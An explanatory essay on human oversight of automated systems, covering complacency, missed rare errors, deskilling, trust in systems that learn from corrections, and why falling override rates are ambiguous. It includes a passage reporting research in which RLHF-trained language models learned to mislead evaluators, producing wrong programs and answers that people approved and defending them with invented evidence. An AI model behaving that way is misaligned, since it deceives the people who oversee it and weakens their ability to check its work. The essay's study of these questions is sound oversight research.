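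Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time. It suits work that people can undo, such as a badly organised function, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, since people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Payments are harder to supervise, because a clerk who misses a mistake has to recover the money after it has gone out.

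Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic's records therefore show overrides increasing as users gain experience and decreasing as the agent changes, but they include no count of the errors people missed in either case.

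Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down. They consider the objection that users will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas users of an agent have to authorise actions while a multi-step plan is already under way. The usage data suggest that people do adapt, at least in how they divide their attention. Only a test with known errors could show whether they catch as many errors after adapting.

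### Reliable systems and rare errors

Two well-established findings in psychology help explain why people catch fewer errors when a system is usually right. The first is complacency, which means checking automation less than the situation requires. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several simulated flight tasks at once, some by hand, while an automated system watched for faults and sometimes missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. People noticed far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant.

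When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Those who missed failures while doing other tasks were able to see them but were paying attention to the other work. A later experiment moved the automated display to the centre of the screen to test whether people missed failures because they had to look away from their other work. Those with constantly reliable automation still monitored it poorly.

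Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This fits the coding studies, since a developer who answers permission prompts is usually trying to finish something else, and each harmless prompt is a reason to focus on that other task. The review also suggests that experience on the job won't prevent complacency, because experienced operators have seen the system work most often.

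Drivers show a similar change over weeks. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent people cars with driver-assistance systems for a month, including one that could keep itself in its lane while the driver supervised. After a month of using that feature, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

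The other finding comes from a study without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The images were no harder when tools were rare, but people who seldom found one gave up looking sooner.

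This matters for any system that improves, because its errors become rarer. Suppose the claims clerk misses errors at the same rates. If 100 of 1,000 claims contain an error, she catches 84 and misses 16. If the software improves until only 10 claims contain an error, she catches 7 and misses 3. Her detection rate falls from 84 to 70 per cent, but fewer wrong payments go out. Overall results can therefore improve even as checking declines, provided the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones. If the software no longer makes small mistakes but still makes an occasional ruinous one, three missed errors could cost more than the earlier sixteen.

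Anthropic's experiment combined both conditions. The testers had other work to do, and the dangerous command was a single prompt in a session that could contain more than 50. Complacency and rarity would each predict a low detection rate, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The difference matters because giving operators nothing else to do should reduce complacency, but dangerous commands would be just as rare.

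### Operators who override more

Operators sometimes defer less to a system over time. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first, though the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Over the next few years, judges drifted back towards their old habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

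Part of the reason is that the judges' aims differed from the purpose of the scores. The Virginia score rated young defendants as more likely to reoffend. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame, and they continued to do so. Experience with the score, however accurate it was, would not remove that disagreement. The judges had also set bail and passed sentence for years without the score, so they had a settled practice to return to. And a judge learns little from following the score. People hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody can show her that someone she detained would have behaved well.

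Doctors override drug warnings more often than automation bias would lead one to expect. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that it could interact with another or that the patient is allergic to it. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of the alerts concerned risks that the doctor already knew about or that did not apply to the patient. People usually call this alert fatigue, meaning that doctors who see many unhelpful warnings learn to dismiss all of them, including the few that matter.

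Exposure alone does not seem to make operators override less. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary-care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly as more of them were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts did not decline over time. The clinicians seem to have been responding to how informative each alert was.

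A drug alert also appears after the doctor has chosen a prescription, whereas a coding agent or the claims software proposes something for a person to review. The doctor can usually override the alert and keep her prescription with a click or two, while accepting it means thinking again and choosing another drug. At a permission prompt, approving takes one key press, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. In both cases, people who see too many messages tend towards the response that takes less effort. The clerk is in the same position as the programmer, since she can approve £1,800 with a click but needs photographs and a reason to pay £1,400.

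Whether experience makes people override more or less probably depends on how often they find the system useful, whether its objectives match theirs, and how much time and effort an override takes. An insurer could change the last of these without changing the model, for example by requiring clerks to enter their own figure before paying. Accepting the software's figure would then no longer be the easy option.

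### Losing the ability to catch errors

An operator who is willing to override still has to recognise the mistake. Bainbridge's warning that monitors lose their skills now has some direct evidence from medicine, in colonoscopy. During this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. (It differs from the detection rate defined earlier, because nobody knows how many patients really had an adenoma.)

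*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. A random schedule then determined which days the software was active. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (795 procedures) to 22.4 per cent (648 procedures).

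Every centre got the software and the study compared earlier patients with later ones, so the schedule did not make this a randomised test of skill loss. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or other trends could still explain the drop. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

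A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

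| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase (three did 25 or fewer), so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

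Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when the doctors were measured. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the same period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be a temporary habit of looking less thoroughly, which ends when doctors stop using the software. They cite earlier research showing that people's eyes travel a shorter distance when the software marks polyps for them. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied much on the software. It did not help them find more polyps while they used it, so they had little to lose when they stopped.

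The Polish arrangement is the closer comparison for an operator who works with a system every day. A clerk who reviews the software's proposals all year has no period without them in which to recover her old habits. If her judgement weakens only while she has the software, it is still weaker whenever she has to check the software's proposals.

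## Do operators trust a system more when it learns from their corrections?

An operator may check a system less after a year simply because she has used it for a year. Retraining the system on her overrides could make her check even less. A claims clerk who has taught the software about old rust might come to see its proposals as partly her own work, or assume that it now covers everything she knows. To find out whether the learning itself matters, an insurer would have to show two clerks the same proposals for the same length of time and let only one believe that the software was learning from her. If that clerk then checked less than the other, experience alone could not explain the difference. Some experiments come close to this comparison, but they are short, and the closest ones measure what people say about a system, not how carefully they check it.

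### Correcting a system that seems to learn

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people recruited online to review the work of a face-detection program. The researchers had faked the program's output by drawing the boxes by hand, and they made 18 of the 90 images wrong. Participants saw three rounds of 30 images and said whether each one was right. One group did only this, while the other also had to fix every mistake by deleting a box or drawing a new one. The researchers told the second group that the program would use their corrections to update itself between rounds, and a 45-second pause made this more believable. In both groups, the program's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent for some participants, stayed at 80 per cent for others, and fell for the rest.

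The people who made corrections thought the program less accurate and trusted it less. Trust here means average agreement with three statements: that the program performed reliably, that its output was as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. The difference in trust was modest. Whether people made corrections explained about 5 per cent of the variation.

Participants who made corrections trusted the program less than those who did not, whether or not it improved. Participants noticed when it improved, and those making corrections were then more confident that it was using them properly than when its accuracy stayed flat. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected making corrections to raise trust in a program that improved, because members of work teams trust a leader more if the leader considers their views. Their explanation is that people remember the program's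 mistakes better than its right answers, because fixing a mistake takes more time and effort than agreeing with a right answer. People may also have found the extra work a nuisance.

The two groups differed in both task and belief, since only the people who drew boxes thought the program was learning. In 2026 Honeycutt and colleagues separated the task from the belief in an experiment with 107 people. Some only marked images right or wrong, while others corrected the boxes. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the program was updating and the rest that their answers would go to the researchers for quality control. Accuracy was 80 per cent throughout.

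Believing that the program was learning did not significantly affect people's trust, how accurate they thought it was, or how they thought it had changed. Participants who drew boxes were more likely than the others to think it had deteriorated, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. According to the paper's abstract, corrections lowered both, which is true of the 2020 experiment but not of this one. The researchers reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups, so the newer experiment isn't an independent check on the older one.

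The finding about belief matters most here, and it is fairly weak evidence. An experiment with 107 people can easily miss a modest effect, and the participants who heard about the updates were not very convinced that the system correctly used their feedback. Their average rating was 4.7 on a seven-point scale, a little above neutral. They had little reason to be more convinced, because the program kept making as many mistakes as before.

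The 2026 paper also reports two experiments with text. A simple classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer-science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. The researchers had deliberately made it slightly worse, so that it treated "hardware", for example, as a sign of history. One group reviewed the results without giving feedback, a second corrected the classifier's decisions, and a third also chose better words than the highlighted ones. The researchers told only the second and third groups that the classifier would update, and again it never did.

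| Experiment | Participants | Average time | Stated trust among those who gave more detailed feedback | Perceived accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | 14 minutes | Lower | Varied with actual accuracy |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | 11 minutes | No significant difference | Fell, though actual accuracy was constant |
| Text, online workers | 144 | 19 minutes | No significant difference | Rose, though actual accuracy was constant |
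| Text, students | 94 | 24 minutes | No significant difference | Rose, though actual accuracy was constant |

In the text experiments, perceived accuracy rose even among people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think that the classifier was changing. Reading its output for 20 minutes was enough to raise it, so the rise may not be unearned trust produced by a learning system. The rise was smaller in the student experiment, where the researchers varied the order of the passages, so the order may have caused some of it.

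Honeycutt and colleagues think that faces and text gave different results because corrections to text were more subjective. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so every correction points out an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system their own view. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments were separate and differed in other ways. The highlighted words also gave people a reason for each decision, and a plausible reason can make a wrong answer look better. The clerk makes both kinds of correction, since the rust on the wing is a fact but the right payment is partly a matter of opinion.

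None of these experiments could show people checking less, because everybody had to judge every item. The researchers also excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the system's errors, which would remove an operator who had started to approve everything. (They excluded few people, never more than one in ten.)

### Control over the result

Forecasting studies measure behaviour, and many find that people use algorithms too little. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept a flawed algorithm if they could alter its answers. Participants predicted how real school students had ranked on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, which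 they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first study, with 288 people, only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. The second study, with 816 people, tested tighter limits. In that study, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust it, 71 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2 percentiles. People evidently wanted some control over the forecasts, but the amount of control mattered little to them.

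The third study is more directly relevant to deference because its 818 participants made two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged and others could adjust them. Everybody then learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round. Using the model's forecasts unchanged was the choice of 30 per cent of those who had been allowed to adjust them, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Being able to override the model seems to have made people more willing to give up that ability. But part of the gap may arise simply because people who had used the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, and so had not found out how bad they were at forecasting.

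Giving up control made sense here, because in the second round people who relied on their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone.

The model never learned from anyone's adjustments, so these studies show that control can raise acceptance without any learning. Control can also raise acceptance of human forecasts. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. The option to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance of the person's from 21 to 41 per cent and of the model's from 46 to 69 per cent. An insurer that gives its clerks an override button may therefore make them more accepting of the software before retraining it.

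### Seeing a system improve

One explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect a machine to repeat its mistakes but expect a person to learn from theirs. If so, evidence that the machine learns should make people more willing to use it. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people, who made forecasts with help from an adviser and had a better chance of a bonus if their forecasts were accurate. The researchers varied whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm, whether participants had already seen how well it performed, and whether it showed an ability to learn.

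People relied on human and algorithmic advisers to a similar extent before they had seen any results. After seeing the algorithm make errors, they relied on it less, but this drop disappeared if the algorithm was visibly learning. Reich, Kaju and Maglio similarly found in 2023 that people were more willing to use an algorithm that had made mistakes if they knew it could learn from them.

Berger and colleagues were interested in systems that improve without asking their users for feedback, so their result concerns learning that users observe but don't cause. Relying more on an improving adviser is also reasonable and does not by itself indicate automation bias.

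Kawaguchi's 2021 field experiment at a vending-machine business is closer to the clerk's situation, because the algorithm used the workers' own forecasts. Workers were then more likely to follow its advice. But, as with Alibaba's packers, they may have done so only because its advice now matched what they would have chosen anyway.

People can also come to rely on a system more as they gain experience, even if the system doesn't learn. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* cites an experiment by Filiz and colleagues (2021) in which people did a series of similar paid tasks and got regular feedback. They became better at judging the limits of their own ability and used an algorithm more often. A clerk who defers more to a system after it has been retrained for a year may have changed in the same way.

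These results may fit together if correcting a system lowers an operator's trust at once and raises it only later. Each correction makes her dwell on an error. Her trust rises only when she notices that the system has stopped making that error, or feels that she has influenced it. In the face experiments, people had to correct 18 obvious errors in about 15 minutes, and most of them saw no improvement. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could adjust a forecast or leave it, and had no obvious errors to correct. A clerk who corrects rust claims for months and then sees the software handle them properly would experience both effects. Her trust might fall at first and recover after retraining, perhaps to a higher level than before. Testing this would take months, and these experiments gave people at most 90 images or 20 forecasts.

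The loss of trust may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid drawing attention to errors by having systems learn from what people do anyway, without asking for corrections. Cursor's Tab feature already works like this. If people become more sceptical because correcting a system takes effort, operators of such systems would lose that reason for scepticism while still seeing the system improve.

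### When an update makes the operator's knowledge out of date

Retraining can make an operator's checking less effective even if her overall trust does not change. With experience, she learns where the system tends to make mistakes and checks most carefully there, but an update can change where those mistakes occur.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an online game. Players inspected 150 objects for defects with a simulated AI assistant. For each object, they could accept the assistant's answer or be given the correct one. Accepting the assistant's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 if it was wrong, while being given the correct answer earned nothing. The assistant was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).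 To make money, players had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares, and accept its answers on the rest.

After 75 objects, the researchers updated the assistant so that it was right 85 per cent of the time. For some players, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, if the assistant had previously failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, the update introduced new kinds of errors, and they did worse than players whose assistant never improved, because they had to learn its errors again.

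The same could happen in the claims office. Suppose the software gets 20 of 200 claims wrong, all involving rust, and the clerk catches every one because she has learned to look for rust. The insurer retrains the software on her corrections, and it now gets only 10 claims wrong, all involving hire cars. If she still checks only for rust, wrong payments rise from zero to ten, even though the software makes half as many errors.

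Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using real data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second model was always better overall, but in one of the tests on hospital deaths its compatibility score was only 40 per cent. The other scores ranged from 53 to 76 per cent.

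Most retraining changes the data much less than that, but the problem remains. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) retrained a simple credit-risk model on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. The new model was as accurate as the old one on average, but it failed on between 5 and 6 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right.

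Srivastava and colleagues also studied updates that add a larger but messier set of examples. These updates often made a model more accurate overall but created many new errors, which tended to fall where the added data were unreliable. This is a particular concern for systems that learn from overrides. If clerks check hire-car claims carelessly, the unreliable labels will be concentrated in those claims, and the new errors will probably appear there too, where the clerks are least likely to catch them.

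Operators could adapt more quickly if they knew what an update had changed, but often they cannot find out. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for this problem, in which even an expert cannot tell why the current version of a model answers the same input differently from the previous version. For example, a doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses, with no way of telling whether the change is an improvement.

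Hatherley argues that users in this position may defer to the new version because they are too tired to work out which answer to believe, or because they assume the latest version must be the best. If that is right, retraining could make operators defer more to a system even if they have seen no evidence that it improved. The argument is philosophical, and no experiment has tested this part of it. Hatherley also considers the objection that human experts change their minds too, and replies that users can at least ask a colleague why they changed their mind.

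Developers could issue a notice with each update, listing changes in the model's performance and known weaknesses. Hatherley points out that this is hardly practical for a system that changes every other day, and Tab changes far more often than that. A general notice may also be little help with the operator's current case, and reading it adds to her work.

Another remedy is to train the new version not to make new errors. Bansal and colleagues do this by minimising

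ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right),

where the loss measures how wrong the model is and the developers choose λ. If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double. In their tests, developers could make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility cost more.

This method depends on knowing which cases the old version got right. If the £1,800 that the clerk approved without looking counts as correct, the extra penalty will make the new version less likely to propose the £1,400 she should have paid.

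## Does a falling override rate mean that the system has improved?

Suppose an insurer retrains its claims software on a year of corrections and then finds that clerks override it less often. The software may be making fewer errors. But the clerks may also be catching fewer of its errors, or they may have stopped changing figures that were right. The override rate combines all three:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

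Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct proposals that clerks override by mistake. The insurer can get the total from the log but not e, d or f, so it can't tell which of them has changed.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this kind of checking. The theory distinguishes between how well people can tell a real signal from noise and how readily they report one. If d and f fall together, the clerks may only have become more reluctant to object. If d falls and f stays the same, they have become worse at telling wrong proposals from right ones.

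### Three rounds of retraining

The numbers in this example are invented. The software handles 10,000 claims and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Of these errors, 800 are obvious, such as a bill for the wrong car, and 200 are subtle, such as old rust under fresh paint. The clerks catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, and they wrongly override 1 per cent of the correct proposals. They therefore make 850 overrides, of which 760 fix errors and 90 replace correct proposals. They miss the other 240 errors.

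The insurer retrains the software, and the new version no longer makes the errors that the clerks caught. On the next 10,000 claims it makes 80 obvious errors and 160 subtle ones. The clerks check as well as before. They catch 104 errors and make about 98 mistaken overrides, so the override rate drops from 8.5 to 2 per cent.

This fall reflects a real improvement, since the clerks now miss 136 errors instead of 240. The clerks have not changed, but their detection rate has dropped from 76 to 43 per cent because most of the remaining errors are subtle. A manager who looked only at that rate would blame the clerks unfairly.

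Mistaken overrides have also grown from 11 to 48 per cent of all overrides. The software now makes far fewer errors for the clerks to catch, and it produces slightly more correct figures that they could wrongly change. If the insurer retrains the software on this second batch of overrides as it did on the first, nearly half of them will train the software on a wrong answer.

After another update, the number of overrides falls again, to about 154. At least two explanations fit.

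| | Round one | Round two | Round three if checking weakened | Round three if the software improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 800 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Subtle errors | 200 | 160 | 160 | 100 |
| Obvious errors caught | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Subtle errors caught | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| All errors caught | 760 | 104 | 56 | 56 |
| Mistaken overrides | 90 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Total overrides | 850 | 202 | 154 | 155 |
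| Errors missed | 240 | 136 | 184 | 84 |

If checking weakened, the update did not improve the software, and wrong payments rose from 136 to 184. If the software improved, wrong payments fell to 84. The logs in these two cases differ by one override in 10,000 claims.

An expert who reviewed the overrides could not tell whether the system had improved or the clerks had become less careful, because she would find 56 good overrides and about 98 bad ones in either case. The mix of obvious and subtle errors might differ, but this isn't a reliable clue, because the mix would be the same if the less careful clerks caught 45 per cent of the obvious errors and 12.5 per cent of the subtle ones. The two cases differ in the claims that the clerks accepted, so she would need to review those as well.

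The total may also fall because the clerks have become better at their job. If the software and the detection rate are the same as in round two, but the clerks make half as many mistaken overrides, the total falls to about 153. An expert could detect this from the overrides alone, because about two in three would be right, compared with about one in three under the other explanations.

Real logs have the same ambiguity. Yu and colleagues found that requests for changes from reviewers of AI-written code fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, which could reflect either better code or weaker checking. Among people who had reviewed more than one company's agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But the samples were small, and all three agents could have improved over the same months.

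### The errors that people miss

The detection rate fell in round two because retraining removed the errors that people notice and left the rest. If retraining had instead removed 76 per cent of each kind, the software would still make 240 errors, but 192 of them would be obvious, and the clerks would miss about 58 instead of 136.

Actual retraining probably falls somewhere between these cases. A model that learns about hidden rust from 40 corrections may also get similar claims right, including ones that clerks never corrected, which would reduce the subtle errors faster than in the example. But it may also learn from the mistaken overrides, and updates can introduce new errors.

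An experiment with language models shows this selection. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write programs that people would approve. The researchers first found that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem, out of an average of 34. Students then had ten minutes to judge each program without knowing whether the model had written it before or after training.

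Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students' approval rate was 18.3 points higher for the trained model's programs. Those programs had fewer of the common errors that people check for, and they were harder to read.

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when people had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Growing complacency can't easily explain this, since the evaluators did not know which model they were judging. The model had also learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The models were small by current standards, and people with more time would probably have caught more wrong answers.

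The catch rates in the claims example are invented too, and real ones may look quite different. *EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI system that rates teaching videos, measured how often experts disagreed with errors that the researchers had planted in its ratings. They caught 29 per cent of errors of two points, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They also disagreed with 10 per cent of the correct ratings. (Disagreeing took less than a real override would, and the experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.)

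With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the clerks would make 1,660 overrides in round one and 1,080 in round two, and nine out of ten of those in round two would be mistaken. Overrides would fall by about a third, while the software's errors fell by about three quarters. The override rate can therefore understate an improvement as well as exaggerate one.

The example also assumes that clerks check as well as before, but people in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's study missed more tools when tools were rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same effect when they reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of these cells on average. False alarms fell as cancerous cells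 became rarer.

If the same holds for overrides, an improving system will lower both d and f, and the override rate will fall faster than the error rate. Part of this change would be sensible, because a clerk who knows that the software is nearly always right should want stronger evidence before she overrides it.

Having several people check each case doesn't necessarily help. If three clerks each catch an error with probability p, and they judge independently, a majority of them catches it with probability

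p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is between zero and one half. A majority vote would raise detection of the obvious errors from 90 to 97 per cent but cut detection of the subtle ones from 20 to about 10 per cent. Epping and colleagues saw this pattern in the students' answers, where majority votes missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. The insurer could instead act whenever any one clerk objects. Three independent clerks would then catch about 49 per cent of the subtle errors, but they would also make nearly three times as many mistaken overrides.

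### Measuring what the log leaves out

To tell whether checking weakened or the software improved, the insurer has to find out how many of the accepted claims were wrong. It could ask an experienced adjuster to settle each claim in a random sample without seeing the software's figure. In round three, 1.9 per cent of accepted claims are wrong if checking weakened and 0.9 per cent if the software improved. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 19 errors in the first case and 9 in the second, a difference that chance variation could hide. With 2,000 claims, the expected numbers are 37 and 17, which are much easier to tell apart.

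The insurer could also test the software separately, by running the old and new versions on the same claims and comparing the results with answers that people worked out without the software's help. This would measure e directly, regardless of how the clerks behaved. The test would need to include recent claims, or it would miss new kinds of error.

The insurer can measure d by planting errors. Of 100 obvious errors planted in round three, the clerks would catch about 60 if their checking had weakened and about 90 if it had not. The planted errors have to resemble those the software currently makes, because clerks tested only on obvious errors in round two would catch 90 per cent of them but 43 per cent of the real errors.

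An expert can review the overrides to count the mistaken ones, and the insurer can estimate f from that count. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing cases and examining the reasons for corrections and the time people spend on reviews, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

Studies of drug alerts show how little an override rate reveals about whether the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In one, doctors overrode 78.2 per cent of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, and expert reviewers considered 29.4 per cent of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of allergy alerts, and reviewers considered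 92 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

If most overrides make decisions worse, a falling override rate is an improvement even when the system itself hasn't improved. The best evidence that this can happen comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

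A judge might override the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate this from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this by extrapolating from judges who released nearly all of their defendants. They could do so because the court's shifts assigned judges to cases almost at random, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants.

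They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everybody. Detention still reduced total misconduct, because people in jail couldn't miss a hearing or commit a crime outside, but the judges were evidently poor at choosing whom to detain.

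The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as the rest and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

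Retraining the algorithm on all these overrides would mostly teach it to make worse decisions. Training it only on the skilled judges' overrides might help, but the developer would have to identify those judges by how their decisions turned out. That may be feasible, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

### What good overrides contribute

Other studies are more favourable to people who override algorithms. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of bail recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge disagreed with the recommendations in 30.1 per cent of cases when they were not shown. Disagreement fell to 24.5 per cent when the judge saw them, but the decisions were no more accurate.

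The algorithm in Dane County also made worse decisions than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations. It recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in about a quarter. Much of the algorithm's disadvantage came from recommending bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Angelova and colleagues would count such a difference as strictness and remove it before comparing skill, so the two bail studies may conflict less than they appear to. In practice, though, it is useful for overrides to correct an algorithm that is too strict.

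The bail studies also have a fairly clear standard for a mistake. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar under several definitions of misconduct. Many operators have wider aims and know things that the system does not. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases, in which child-protection teams decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up an algorithm's score, which predicted the chance that the child would later go into foster care.

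Children in the group with the scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated the same share of families as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them to think about what had changed in a family, which the score did not capture. They also seem to have considered whether an investigation would help, as well as how high the risk was. Under the formula, a worker who closes a high-scoring case because a visit would achieve nothing might count as missing an error or making a mistaken override, even though she was judging the value of a visit rather than the level of risk.

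Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the effect on injuries, because legal and practical constraints prevented the trial from including a group in which the algorithm made the decisions by itself.
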